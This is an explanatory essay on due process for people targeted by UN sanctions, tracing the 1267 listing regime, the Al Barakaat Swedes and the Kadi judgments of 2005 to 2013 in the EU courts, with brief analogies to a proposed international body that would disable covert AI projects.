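# Due process for targets of international enforcement: from the Kadi case to AI regimes

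## How did the UN come to punish individuals without a hearing?

Due process is the set of procedural protections owed to someone against whom an authority uses power: notice, reasons, a hearing, an independent decision-maker and a remedy. Courts and legislatures developed these protections inside states, where police forces, tax offices and ministries hold the power. International bodies dealt mostly with governments, so they faced the problem late. At the end of the 1990s, the United Nations Security Council began to order sanctions against people it named. The best-known of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, lost access to his assets in Europe in October 2001 and fought the freeze until the European courts struck down the European measures that imposed it. His case is now a standard reference on what an international enforcer owes its targets. Published treaty proposals raise the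 same issue for artificial intelligence, because they would authorise an international body to disable AI projects hidden from an agreement that forbids or limits them, although no such body exists.

### The powers of the Security Council

Under the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, the Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

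The Security Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may order measures short of armed force under Article 41 or, if it considers those inadequate, military action under Article 42. Article 41 gives as examples the interruption of trade, transport and communications and the breaking of diplomatic relations, all of which are measures against states. It does not mention private persons or their bank accounts, but its list is open-ended, and the Council later relied on that to target individuals.

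Two further articles give these decisions unusual force. Member states agree in Article 25 to carry them out, and Article 103 gives a state's duties under the Charter priority over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. Because human rights treaties are international agreements, a European government ordered to freeze a resident's account could argue that the Charter displaced the resident's right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 24 does bind the Council to the purposes of the UN, which Article 1 says include respect for human rights, but the Charter gives individuals no forum in which to enforce that duty.

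### From embargoes to named people

None of this troubled lawyers much while the Council aimed its sanctions at whole countries. The problem with those sanctions was their effect on ordinary people. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed a comprehensive embargo, which it kept through the decade because it was not satisfied that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. A panel of UN officials set up by the Council described the results in its *Report of the second panel established pursuant to the note* (United Nations, 1999). Income per head had fallen from 3,416 dollars in 1984 to under 1,036 in 1998, and access to drinking water in towns was half its 1990 level. The panel concluded, in a passage that Human Rights Watch (2000) quoted, that without the combined effects of war damage and sanctions Iraqis "would not be undergoing such deprivations".

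In March 2000 Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council that the UN stood "accused of causing suffering to an entire population", according to the United Nations (2000) summary of the meeting. Annan relied partly on a 1999 survey of child deaths in Iraq by Unicef, the UN children's fund, which was the source of the much-repeated figure of 500,000 excess deaths. That figure was wrong. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the survey with three large ones carried out after 2003, found no sign in them of a huge and lasting rise in child deaths, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the data. The hardship was still real, and diplomats had already begun to look for narrower sanctions.

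They settled on sanctions against the people thought responsible. *Security Council Committee on Angola Issues First List of UNITA Officials* (United Nations, 1997) announced a travel ban on named leaders of an Angolan rebel movement, and the committee was already considering adult members of their families. Switzerland hosted meetings on financial sanctions at Interlaken in 1998 and 1999, and Germany and Sweden followed with talks on travel bans, arms embargoes and implementation. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) traces these talks but dates the first UN listing of an individual to April 2000, later than the Angola list.

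The 1267 regime, which became the largest programme, began with Resolution 1267 of October 1999. The resolution put pressure on the Taliban, then in power in Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden for the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. A Sanctions Committee of all fifteen Security Council members ran the regime. Its first listing, on 12 April 2000, was of the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, according to his United Nations (2001) entry. The next batch appeared in January 2001, in the United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Afghanistan Designates Further Individuals, Financial Entities* (2001). That batch covered Taliban ministers, governors and embassy staff by job title, then gave ten names under the heading of bin Laden and his associates. For one of the ten, the committee published an alias, a date and place of birth and a presumed nationality, but did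 not say what he had done.

A senior UN official later told Biersteker and van den Herik that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". The planners had expected to target rulers and their circles, who attract little sympathy and have other ways to defend themselves. The official's recollection may oversimplify what happened. *Strengthening Targeted Sanctions Through Fair and Clear Procedures*, a 2006 Watson Institute white paper that Biersteker wrote with Sue Eckert, says the Interlaken meetings addressed a right to petition for removal, whereas the 2026 article finds no formal discussion of due process there. Whatever the diplomats discussed, none of it made its way into the 1267 regime, whose committee had no procedure for removing names when it listed its first ones.

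After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the committee turned from ministers to suspected financiers, which meant businessmen, charities and money-transfer firms. The United States proposed names and the committee added them. The case often rested on classified intelligence that the other members did not see, and hardly anyone questioned it, according to Biersteker and Eckert (2009). Their paper, *Addressing Challenges to Targeted Sanctions*, traces many of the later lawsuits to this period, from late 2001 to mid-2002. By October 2009 the 1267 list held 397 individuals and 107 organisations. Other sanctions regimes also adopted the method, and 536 of the 879 UN listings in force in 2025 had nothing to do with terrorism.

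### How a name went on the list

A listing began when a government proposed a name to the Sanctions Committee, with whatever supporting material it chose to share. The other members then had a short time to object. Even in 2006, when the Watson Institute urged five to ten working days for all committees, the period could be as short as two or three. In that time a delegation in New York had to consult its capital, where officials had to check whether they had any information on the person. If nobody objected, the name went on the list.

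The UN then circulated the list, and Article 25 obliged every member state to freeze whatever funds the person held on its territory. In the European Union, a single regulation imposed the freeze in all member states. The targets were the last to find out, and some reportedly learned of their listing from unofficial sources. Warning them beforehand would have given them time to move the money, but the early procedure did nothing afterwards to make up for the lack of warning.

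Getting off the list was harder than getting on it. From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to take the case up with the government that had proposed them, and that November the committee wrote a delisting mechanism into its rules, as the United Nations' *1267 Committee Approves New Guidelines* (2002) reported. A person whose government would not help had nobody else to ask until 2006, when the Council opened the Focal Point, an office that received requests and passed them on. The committee added a name if no member objected, but removing one required every member's agreement, including that of the state behind the listing if it sat on the committee.

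### Three Swedes

On 7 November 2001 President George W. Bush froze the assets of Al Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network, and of 61 other organisations and individuals. Two days later the UN Sanctions Committee extended its own list to match. The additions included three Swedish citizens of Somali origin who belonged to the network: Abdirisak Aden, Abdulaziz Abdi Ali and Yusaf Ahmed Ali. The men said they had only sent money to their families in Somalia. Sweden froze their accounts because the UN required it to, without knowing the case against them. According to *Swedish Government Requests Review of 3 Somali Swedes on U.S. Terrorist List*, it then asked for a way to find out whether they were guilty.

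A freeze of this kind covers everything a person owns and forbids others to supply them with funds, so wages, rent and groceries all become legal problems. Hiring a lawyer is also difficult. Export Law Blog's *Yusaf Ahmed Ali Removed from SDN List*, writing about the parallel American list, pointed out that the target has no money for a lawyer and that the lawyer may accept payment only under a government licence. The UN allowed exemptions for basic needs, but governments had to request them, and by early 2006 they had done so for only 23 of the 345 individuals then on the 1267 list. The Watson Institute thought that the stigma might outlast the financial damage, especially for people in business. People who were on no list suffered too. The Los Angeles Times' *Somalis Lose Cash Lifeline* found people in Somalia afraid that closing Al Barakaat, which carried much of the money sent home by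 Somalis abroad, could bring back the famine of a decade before.

The three men had advantages that most listed people lack. Swedish members of the European Parliament took up their cause, protesting that the UN had acted "without a shred" of evidence (Banks 2002), and their government lobbied Washington. The United States still held out longer over Yusaf Ahmed Ali than over the other two, citing "unresolved questions", and gave way only after further Swedish pressure. Diplomacy got the men off the list without anyone having to decide whether the allegations were true. The American evidence never came before a tribunal, so the public record cannot show whether it was weak or only secret.

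### What due process would have required

Biersteker and van den Herik divide the protections between the body that lists people and a separate body that reviews its decisions. Their account includes seven elements.

- **Notice.** The authority tells the person about the measure and how to contest it. With a freeze, this can come just after the event.
- **Reasons.** The person receives the factual grounds in enough detail to answer them. "Associated with Al-Qaida" gives an innocent person nothing to rebut; a dated payment to a named recipient does. Reasons in turn depend on clear criteria for listing and on a standard of evidence.
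- **Access.** The person can approach both the listing body and a reviewer in their own name, without a government to sponsor them.
- **A hearing.** The person can give their own account, dispute the allegations, point out a mistaken identity or show that they have changed their conduct. Legal assistance belongs here as well.
- **Independent review.** Someone outside the listing body examines whether the facts support the measure.
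- **A binding remedy.** The reviewer can end the measure. Advice that the listing body may ignore falls short of this on paper, which is why lawyers still argue over the UN Ombudsperson, the official who has reviewed 1267 cases since 2010 and can only recommend.
- **Periodic review.** The authority re-examines every listing at intervals, whether or not the person asks, because the grounds for a preventive measure can lapse.

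The three Swedes had none of these when the freeze took effect. Biersteker and van den Herik find that the UN's original procedure failed on every element they compare, and that every UN mechanism since has lacked periodic review. Human Rights Watch raised the problem as early as March 2002, when it asked the Council for reasons, a chance to prepare a defence, a hearing and a review, in a statement carried by Global Policy Forum.

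The Council's defenders replied that the standards of a criminal trial do not apply to a listing, because it is a political and preventive act that records a finding of association, convicts nobody and is meant to be temporary. Biersteker and Eckert accept much of this. The argument shows that a sanctions committee need not behave like a criminal court, but not that the target is owed nothing, and it weakens with every year that a "temporary" freeze stays in force with no end date.

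Legal systems insist on these protections partly because officials make mistakes. In a 2010 UK Supreme Court judgment quoted in *Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos, 2013), Lord Rodger wrote that mistakes in listing "will inevitably occur" and that those wrongly listed had no realistic prospect of putting matters right. The listed person often holds the facts that would expose an error, such as what a payment was for, and the committee will not learn them if it never asks. Lord Rodger also worried that governments might find listing "a convenient means of crippling political opponents", which is harder to do when they must give reasons to an independent reviewer.

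A hearing also shows respect, because it treats the person as someone whose answer counts, even when the outcome stays the same. When the European Court of Justice ruled for Al Barakaat in 2008, Aden told reporters that the judgment confirmed the men's long-standing claim of "a violation of our legal rights", according to The Local's *EU court exonerates Somali-born Swedes* (2008).

The Council also had a practical interest in due process, since it depends on states to carry out its asset freezes. By 2006 more than fifty member states had voiced concern about the lack of due process, and some had become reluctant to propose names for the sanctions list.

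All seven elements took shape around asset freezes, which leave the assets intact. A bank can unfreeze an account on the day an error comes to light. A body that disabled a data centre on suspicion of a covert AI project might destroy equipment beyond repair and stop the work of other customers who used the same machines. Advance notice would also be riskier, because a developer with a few hours' warning could copy a model to another site. Biersteker and van den Herik accept that the parts of an effective remedy can take different forms in different settings. Which of the seven elements could such a body grant before it acted, which could it grant only afterwards, and how much would a remedy help if the equipment had already been destroyed?

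## How did Yassin Kadi win in the European courts?

A listed person had no court in which to sue the Security Council, so Kadi sued the European Union, which had frozen his assets in Europe through a regulation. The litigation ran from December 2001 to July 2013 and produced four judgments. He lost the first and won the rest, but none ended the freeze, which lasted until the UN took him off its list in October 2012.

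Kadi brought two lawsuits in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. The Court of First Instance, which became the General Court in December 2009, heard each one first, and the Court of Justice heard the appeals. Kadi's opponents were the Commission, the EU's executive, and the Council of the European Union (EU Council), made up of ministers from the member states. Several governments supported them, the United Kingdom most persistently.

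### The listing of October 2001

On 12 October 2001 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control declared Kadi a "Specially Designated Global Terrorist". The United States then asked the UN to list him, and the Sanctions Committee did so on 17 October, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the last of the four judgments. On 19 October the Commission added his name to the annex of the EU regulation, and the freeze took effect the next day.

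The public entry for Kadi gave only three versions of his name and "Jeddah, Saudi Arabia". The list covered associates of Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida and the Taliban, so he could infer what kind of accusation he faced, but he did not receive the reasons for his listing until October 2008.

Kadi described himself as an international businessman with substantial interests in the EU. He denied ever having supported terrorism and said the freeze had stopped him from managing his business and damaged his reputation. The Court of First Instance's *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005) also records his attempts to be heard. He approached the Sanctions Committee, which replied that it did not accept representations from individuals and that complaints about national sanctions belonged in the courts. In March 2002 his lawyers wrote to Saudi Arabia's representative at the UN and got no reply. He also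 challenged a separate British freeze in the United Kingdom, but the government argued that the case was futile while the EU regulation, which applied there directly, remained in force.

Kadi had already challenged that regulation on 18 December 2001. He argued that he had been denied a fair hearing and effective judicial review, and that the freeze violated his right to property. He accepted that nobody could have warned him before the original freeze, but he wanted a chance to answer the allegations afterwards. He asked the judges either to examine the evidence against him or to strike down the regulation because it left them no means of doing so.

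### 2005: the lower court defers to the Security Council

The court first considered whether the EU had the power to freeze an individual's assets at all, a point Kadi had dropped. The EU treaty of the time provided for economic sanctions against countries. But by May 2002, when the EU adopted the version of the regulation at issue, the Taliban had lost power, and the targets did not need to have ties to any government. The judges still held that the EU had the power, by combining the treaty's articles on sanctions with a clause meant to fill gaps in the treaty. They reasoned that states were no longer the only source of threats to peace.

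The Court of First Instance began its analysis of Kadi's rights with Article 103 of the UN Charter, which puts the duty to carry out the Security Council's decisions above other treaties. The EU is not a member of the UN, so the Charter does not bind it directly. But its member states had accepted the Charter before they were bound by the EU treaty, and they could not give the EU more freedom than they had themselves. The court concluded that the EU's own treaty required it to implement the resolutions.

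The EU institutions had copied Kadi's name from the UN list and had no discretion to leave it out. The court reasoned that if the regulation violated his rights, the fault lay in the Security Council's resolutions, so judging the regulation would mean indirectly judging those resolutions. It held that it had no authority to do this under EU law.

The court's one exception was that it could check the resolutions against *jus cogens*, the small set of higher rules in international law that bind everyone, including UN organs, and that no state may depart from, even by treaty. The usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. A resolution that broke such a rule would bind neither the member states nor the EU.

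The court rejected Kadi's complaints under this standard. It held that *jus cogens* could at most forbid arbitrary deprivation of property. The court found that the freeze was not arbitrary, because it served the campaign against terrorism, restricted the use of his assets without taking them away, and allowed exemptions for food, rent and medicine. It also held that the EU Council did not have to hear Kadi, since nothing he said could have changed its decision. Kadi had argued that this lack of discretion was the very problem with the regulation.

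The judges acknowledged that Kadi seemed to have no chance of effectively disputing the evidence, and that there was "no judicial remedy available" to him, because the Security Council had not created an independent court to hear such cases. They held that the lack of a remedy did not in itself violate *jus cogens*. In their view, his interest in a hearing on the merits did not outweigh the public interest in peace and security, and he could still ask a government to take his case to the Sanctions Committee. They also gave weight to the Security Council's practice of reconsidering the sanctions every 12 or 18 months, although it reconsidered the sanctions as a whole and did not re-examine each name.

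On 21 September 2005 the court dismissed Kadi's action and ordered him to pay the EU Council's costs. It dismissed Al Barakaat's parallel case the same day.

Kadi and several governments objected to the exception for *jus cogens* on appeal. Kadi called it incoherent, since a resolution that was immune from review should have been immune on every ground. The United Kingdom cross-appealed to have that part of the judgment set aside, and France and the Netherlands also opposed any review of resolutions. Those governments and the Commission added that the rights to a fair hearing and to property could not be *jus cogens*, because the law permits limits on both.

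### 2008: reviewing the regulation and leaving the resolution alone

Before the Court of Justice decides a major case, an advocate general gives an independent opinion, which does not bind the judges. Miguel Poiares Maduro gave his on 16 January 2008 and sided with Kadi. A press release, *Advocate General Poiares Maduro Suggests That the Court Annul the Council Regulation* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2008), sets out his reasons. He argued that EU law determines what effect international obligations have inside the EU, and that its most important condition is respect for fundamental rights. He denied that the subject was too political for judges. He wrote that courts should be more vigilant when the danger seems extraordinary and the pressure to disregard individual rights is strong. He also argued that because the UN offered no independent tribunal, the EU needed one when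 it carried out the Security Council's decisions.

The Court of Justice decided Kadi's and Al Barakaat's appeals together on 3 September 2008. NYU Law School's course materials, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), reprint the judgment.

The lower court had treated the regulation and the resolution as a single object of review, but the Court of Justice separated them. It could review the regulation because EU institutions had adopted it, and every measure they adopt must respect fundamental rights to be lawful. It declined to review the resolution, even against *jus cogens*, so in this respect it claimed less power than the lower court had. Annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law.

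The Court still had to explain why the UN Charter did not override those rights within the EU. It described the EU treaty as a constitutional charter whose basic principles no other international agreement can alter. Even if the UN Charter had a place in the EU's hierarchy of rules, it would rank below the treaty and fundamental rights, though above ordinary EU legislation. The treaty let member states depart from some EU rules, including those on trade, to honour older commitments or help keep the peace, but the Court held that this permission did not extend to fundamental rights.

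The court added that the Charter leaves each state to choose how to put a resolution into effect, so UN law did not exclude judicial review of the chosen method. This is the least convincing step in its reasoning, because a state may choose how to freeze an account but must still freeze it, and a court that annuls the freeze can leave the state in breach of the resolution.

As a fallback, the Commission argued that the Court should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable opportunity to be heard. By 2008, listed people could apply directly to the UN's Focal Point for removal. The Court replied that the procedure was still diplomatic. Applicants could not argue their case before the Sanctions Committee, even through a lawyer, and any committee member could veto removal. The committee did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence, or explain a refusal.

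### Surprise first, reasons afterwards

The Court's one large concession to the authorities on procedure was that they did not have to give Kadi reasons or a hearing before they first listed him, because a warning would have let him move his money. The Court reasoned that an asset freeze must by its nature have "a surprise effect" and apply at once. Kadi had accepted this from the start, so the Court never had to test the exception against a target who disputed it.

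The exception covered only the time before the measure took effect. The authorities owed Kadi the grounds either when they listed him or as swiftly as possible afterwards. He needed them to defend himself and to decide whether a lawsuit was worth bringing, and the judges needed them to review the listing. Security might justify withholding some material from him, but courts could still review a measure that was said to concern terrorism. Judges would have to find techniques that protected sources and still gave him a fair procedure.

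The EU Council had sent Kadi nothing in almost seven years. It gave the Court no evidence either, because it maintained that judges were not entitled to examine any. The Court therefore found that it could not carry out a review, and that the EU had infringed Kadi's rights of defence and his right to an effective legal remedy.

The court also found a breach of Kadi's right to property, but on narrow grounds. It accepted that freezing a suspected terrorist financier's assets could be justified in principle, given the importance of fighting terrorism and the exemptions for basic expenses. Kadi's freeze was unjustified because it restricted his property considerably and he had had no opportunity to put his case to the authorities.

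The argument from surprise would also apply to a covert AI project. But the Court accepted it for a measure that it described as temporary, precautionary and not supposed to deprive anyone of property. It did not consider measures that destroy their target.

The Court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and Al Barakaat, but kept its effects in place for up to three months, so Kadi's funds stayed frozen even though he had won. Immediate annulment would have given the two time to move their funds out of reach of a new freeze. The defects were also procedural, so the Court could not rule out that the freeze might prove justified on the merits.

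### The reasons arrive, and the Commission relists him

The chairman of the Sanctions Committee then sent a summary of its reasons for listing Kadi to France's ambassador to the UN on 21 October 2008. The Commission passed the summary to Kadi the next day and gave him until 10 November to comment.

The summary linked Kadi to bin Laden through a charity he had helped found, a man he had hired to run its European offices, a Bosnian bank in which he held shares, and several firms in Albania. Kadi replied on the last day allowed, disputing every allegation and asking to see the evidence. He supplied documents to show that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each decided not to pursue a criminal investigation of him.

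On 28 November the Commission adopted a new regulation that kept him on the list. In the preamble, the Commission said it had carefully considered his comments and found the listing justified by his association with Al-Qaida. The regulation entered into force on 3 December, just as the Court's three months expired. It applied retroactively from May 2002, partly to protect businesses that had relied on the old regulation. The Commission later confirmed in court that it had held no evidence beyond the summary.

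### 2010: the General Court asks for the evidence

Kadi sued again in February 2009. The General Court ruled for him on 30 September 2010, applying the 2008 judgment's call for "in principle the full review" of EU measures. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* notes that the General Court did so "not without some perplexity", since the Court of Justice had overturned its earlier, deferential ruling.

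The Commission and the EU Council argued that the Court of Justice had never settled how closely judges should review the freeze on Kadi's assets. The General Court thought it obvious that judges had to examine the evidence behind the stated reasons, and check whether it was accurate, reliable and consistent, as long as the UN's procedure clearly failed to guarantee effective judicial protection. This applied even to secret evidence. The court also stressed that the freeze had lasted almost ten years.

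The General Court found that the Commission had respected Kadi's rights of defence only superficially. The Commission had treated the Sanctions Committee's findings as binding, had never considered departing from them in light of his comments, and had made no real effort to refute his documents. It had also refused him access to the evidence, giving him only a few vague allegations, which the court found inadequate. The court annulled the new regulation as far as it concerned him.

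In October 2010 the Council Legal Service told the member states' ambassadors in *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010) that the EU courts were now to carry out a "full and rigorous review" of measures implementing the UN list. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom appealed with the support of thirteen other member states, so fourteen of the EU's 27 governments formally opposed the ruling. The freeze continued because the annulment of an EU regulation does not take effect while an appeal is pending.

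In October 2012 the Sanctions Committee removed Kadi from the UN list after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case, and the EU delisted him the same month. The appeals continued because the lawfulness of the 2008 relisting was still in dispute. In March 2013 Advocate General Yves Bot advised the Court to side with the governments. Courthouse News, reporting on his opinion, described Kadi as "a known associate of Osama bin Laden", although no EU court had found this and the UN had delisted him five months earlier.

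### The case for leaving it to the Security Council

The appellants mainly argued that judicial review would undermine collective security. States had given the Security Council primary responsibility for peace, and an asset freeze works only if all of them apply it immediately and in the same way. If European courts could reopen the decision, they would replace the Security Council's judgment with their own, and other states could not rely on the freeze being complete. EU members would also face contradictory duties, since the UN would order them to freeze an account that an EU court had ordered them to release. The EU Council asked the Court of Justice to reconsider its 2008 ruling and give the regulation immunity from review.

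The Commission and the United Kingdom joined the Council in arguing, more moderately, that even if judges could review a listing, they should intervene only for manifest error, as they do elsewhere when an authority makes complex political assessments. They also made the familiar argument that a freeze is preventive and does not call for the scrutiny of a criminal trial. They added that governments had given the evidence to the Sanctions Committee in confidence, and that the EU often could not obtain it. Lastly, they argued that the UN had improved its procedure by creating the Ombudsperson and, in 2011, by ending the requirement that every committee member agree to remove a name from the list.

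Kadi replied that the Court had settled the question of immunity in 2008, between the same parties and on the same arguments. He argued that reviewing the regulation did not challenge the Security Council's primacy, and that the freeze had lasted so long that it had become punitive in his case. He also said that the Commission had not tried to obtain the evidence from the Sanctions Committee, and that the Ombudsperson could not compel the committee or governments to do anything.

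On 18 July 2013, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to reconsider. It held that respect for the UN's institutions did not exempt the EU's own measures from review. It called judicial review indispensable to a fair balance between international security and the rights of the person concerned, and described both as values that the UN and the EU share. Review mattered all the more because a freeze seriously disrupts a person's work and family life and exposes them to public suspicion, and because the UN procedure, though improved, still did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

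This answers the claim that review is illegitimate better than it answers the worry about gaps in enforcement. The Court did not explain what a member state should do if the UN insisted on a freeze that an EU court had permanently annulled. It did not have to decide this in Kadi's case, because the Commission relisted him in 2008 before the grace period ended, and the UN had withdrawn its demand by 2013. The governments' objections did have some effect on the standard of review, because the Court corrected the General Court on several points in their favour.

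### The 2013 test

The test sets duties for both the authority that lists a person and the court that reviews the listing. The authority must disclose the evidence it holds and relies on, including at least the Sanctions Committee's summary of reasons. It must let the person respond, and then examine carefully and impartially whether the reasons are well founded. Its decision must give individual, specific and concrete reasons. For a first listing, the authority can disclose the evidence after the freeze. To keep someone on the list, it must disclose the evidence before it decides, because the person already knows about the freeze and surprise is no longer needed.

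If the person's answer raises doubts, the authority may have to ask the Sanctions Committee, and through it the government that proposed the name, for more information. Under this rule, the Commission could no longer treat the UN list as conclusive.

The judges first ask whether each reason is detailed and specific enough to answer. They then ask whether the listing rests on "a sufficiently solid factual basis", which means checking the alleged facts as well as the plausibility of the reasons. The authority bears the burden of proof, so the listed person does not have to prove a negative, such as never having financed Al-Qaida. The authority need not produce everything behind the summary, but what it produces must support the reasons it relies on. The Court did not specify a degree of probability for this standard, so judges in later cases would have to decide what counts as sufficiently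 solid.

What happens to secret material depends on who is withholding it, and from whom.

If the authority cannot or will not give the judges the evidence they ask for, the judges decide on the material they have. In Kadi's case, that was the summary, his comments and documents, and the Commission's reply. The judges disregard any reason that this material is not enough to establish.

If the authority shows evidence to the judges but wants to keep it from the listed person, the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, the authority can either disclose the evidence or do without it. If it is, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. Undisclosed evidence can still count against the person, but the judges must consider how far the person's inability to comment on it reduces its value.

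With these rules, the Court of Justice corrected the General Court, which had treated the failure to disclose the evidence as a violation in itself. The Court of Justice pointed out that the Commission could not disclose evidence it did not have, and that not having it did not infringe Kadi's rights. But without that evidence, the Commission could not prove the allegations against him. Under the same rule, an enforcement body would lose in court if it disabled a suspected AI project on one government's word and could not persuade that government to show the court its evidence.

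One substantiated reason is enough to uphold a listing if it is specific and sufficient by itself. The Court explained that this is because the freeze is preventive. Unlike a criminal sentence, which can be shortened when one of several convictions falls away, a freeze either applies or does not, so one well-founded link to terrorist financing justifies it even if every other allegation fails. This helps the authorities, who can make several allegations and need to substantiate only one. In 2013, none of the Commission's five allegations against Kadi was enough to uphold his listing.

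### The allegations against Kadi

Only the allegation about Albania was too vague. According to the summary, Kadi had owned several firms there that funnelled money to extremists or gave them jobs controlling the firms' funds, and bin Laden had supplied the working capital for four or five of the firms. The summary did not name the firms or the extremists, and it gave no dates. Kadi could have rebutted this only by accounting for every business he had ever owned in the country.

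The General Court had found the summary as a whole too vague. The Court of Justice assessed each allegation separately and found four of the five specific enough for Kadi to answer, but it rejected those four for lack of evidence.

The most important allegation concerned the Muwafaq Foundation. Kadi acknowledged being a founding trustee and taking part in its international strategic decisions. The summary described the foundation as operating under Makhtab al-Khidamat, a predecessor of Al-Qaida that bin Laden had helped to found, and alleged that Muwafaq had joined Al-Qaida after June 2001. Kadi replied that it was a charity, mainly for famine relief and particularly active in Sudan, and produced documents to show that it had ceased operating by 1998. The Commission answered that an inactive foundation still existed in law and so could have joined Al-Qaida. This showed only that it was possible.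 The Court found that nobody had produced anything to substantiate the foundation's links with terrorism, so Kadi's role in it did not matter.

In 1992 Kadi had hired Shafiq Al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices, on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in Afghanistan in the 1980s. The summary alleged that Al-Ayadi was working under agreements with bin Laden at the time. Kadi admitted hiring Al-Ayadi, but said that the foundation's work in Europe was to help refugees from Bosnia and Croatia and that he had no reason to suspect either man in 1992. Bin Laden had been regarded as a Western ally against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and the UN did not list Al-Ayadi until October 2001 or Julaidan until September 2002. The Commission argued that the three men belonged to a single network, regardless of what Kadi knew.

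The Court came closest to accepting the case against him on this point. It said that this evidence might have been enough to list him in 2002. It was no longer enough by 2008, because the events were sixteen years old and the Commission had added no further evidence. An authority therefore cannot keep a preventive measure in force indefinitely on the original evidence alone.

Another allegation rested on a statement supposedly made in 1995 by Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of the militant group Al-Gama'at al-Islamiyya. He reportedly said that the foundation gave logistical and financial support to a battalion of mujahidin, or Islamist fighters, in Bosnia. Kadi said he did not know Kassem and had never supported such fighters. The Commission thought it irrelevant whether they knew each other. But the judges lacked the information to judge whether Kassem's statement was accurate or how much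 weight it deserved.

The last allegation was that people "may have" met at Depositna Banka, a bank in Sarajevo, to plan an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. Kadi was a major shareholder in the bank, and Al-Ayadi held his shares as nominee. The General Court had found the allegation too vague because of the words "may have". The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that a listing can rest on suspicion, so an authority may state its reasons as possibilities if it can show that the suspicion is justified. Kadi submitted auditors' reports for 1999 to 2002 and a study by a financial analyst whom a Swiss magistrate had engaged. He pointed out that none of them suggested the bank had funded terrorism. He added that the Saudi authorities would surely have questioned the bank's Saudi owner about a plot against a target in Saudi Arabia, and never had. The Commission produced no evidence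 of the meetings.

The Court dismissed the appeals and ordered the Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom to pay Kadi's costs. It found that Kadi had answered the allegations in detail and that nobody had supported them with evidence, but it did not find that they were false. Kadi was already off the list, so the judgment released no money. The Court still saw value in annulment, because it erases the measure retroactively and, by recognising that the listing was unlawful, may restore a person's reputation or serve as a form of reparation.

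## Did other courts follow Kadi, and were they right to?

Few judges outside Luxembourg copied the Court of Justice's reasoning, but several reached similar results. The cases all involved a government carrying out a binding UN order and a person who said the order violated a basic right. Some courts reviewed only the government's own measure, as the Court of Justice had done. Others interpreted the UN resolution as not requiring the alleged violation, and some deferred to the Security Council or to their own government.

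### Reviewing the government's own measure

Seven weeks after Kadi's first victory, the UN Human Rights Committee ruled on a complaint against Belgium. The committee is a panel of independent experts, separate from the Security Council, that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. The complainants, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, were a married couple who ran the European branch of an American Islamic charity. Belgium opened a criminal investigation into them in September 2002 and soon afterwards gave their names to the Sanctions Committee, which listed them in January 2003. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered the government to request their removal, and the criminal case later collapsed. Belgium made the request, but the Sanctions Committee kept them on the list.

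The experts accepted that they could not judge the Security Council but held that they could judge Belgium. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up of the Human Rights Committee on individual communications* (2009) records breaches of articles 12 and 17 of the Covenant, which protect freedom of movement and a person's privacy and reputation. According to *Human Rights Committee decision* (2008), Belgium had objected to the travel ban but felt obliged to enforce it. The experts counted this objection against Belgium, because the Covenant allows limits on travel only where they are necessary, and a government that was asking for the couple's delisting evidently did not think the ban was necessary. Belgium had also put the couple's names forward before its own investigators had finished.

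The experts told Belgium to do all it could to get the couple off the list, and the Sanctions Committee removed them in July 2009. The ruling was a weaker precedent than the Kadi judgments because the experts' views do not bind states as a judgment does, and these views rested heavily on Belgium's part in the listing, a role most governments could deny having played. The experts also rejected the complaint about access to a court, because the Brussels court had heard the couple and Belgium had obeyed it. They said little about Article 103, the Charter's priority rule. Marko Milanovic, a specialist in international law, called the outcome a missed opportunity in the subtitle of his critical review, *The human rights committee's views in Sayadi v. Belgium* (2009).

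The UK Supreme Court decided *Ahmed v HM Treasury* on more domestic grounds in January 2010. Five men challenged asset freezes, whose targets Lord Hope described as "effectively prisoners of the state". Two of the men, Mohammed al-Ghabra and Hani Youssef, were on the 1267 list. Ministers had imposed the freezes by executive order under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government carry out Security Council decisions without a vote in Parliament. The European Convention on Human Rights was little help to the men, because Britain's highest court had held in 2007 that Article 103 gave Security Council resolutions priority over it. The justices relied instead on an old common-law rule that general words in a statute do not allow ministers to take away basic rights. Al-Ghabra and Youssef had lost the right to challenge their listing in court, and Parliament had never clearly authorised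 that.

Lord Brown dissented on the order that implemented the 1267 list. He thought Parliament had passed the 1946 Act so that Britain could comply in full with whatever the Security Council demanded. The majority held that Parliament had not authorised such a freeze, without denying that it could. They quashed the orders and refused to delay the effect of their ruling. The men's assets stayed frozen even though they had won. Two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed an emergency act that revived the freezes Britain had chosen for itself, and the EU regulation still covered al-Ghabra and Youssef.

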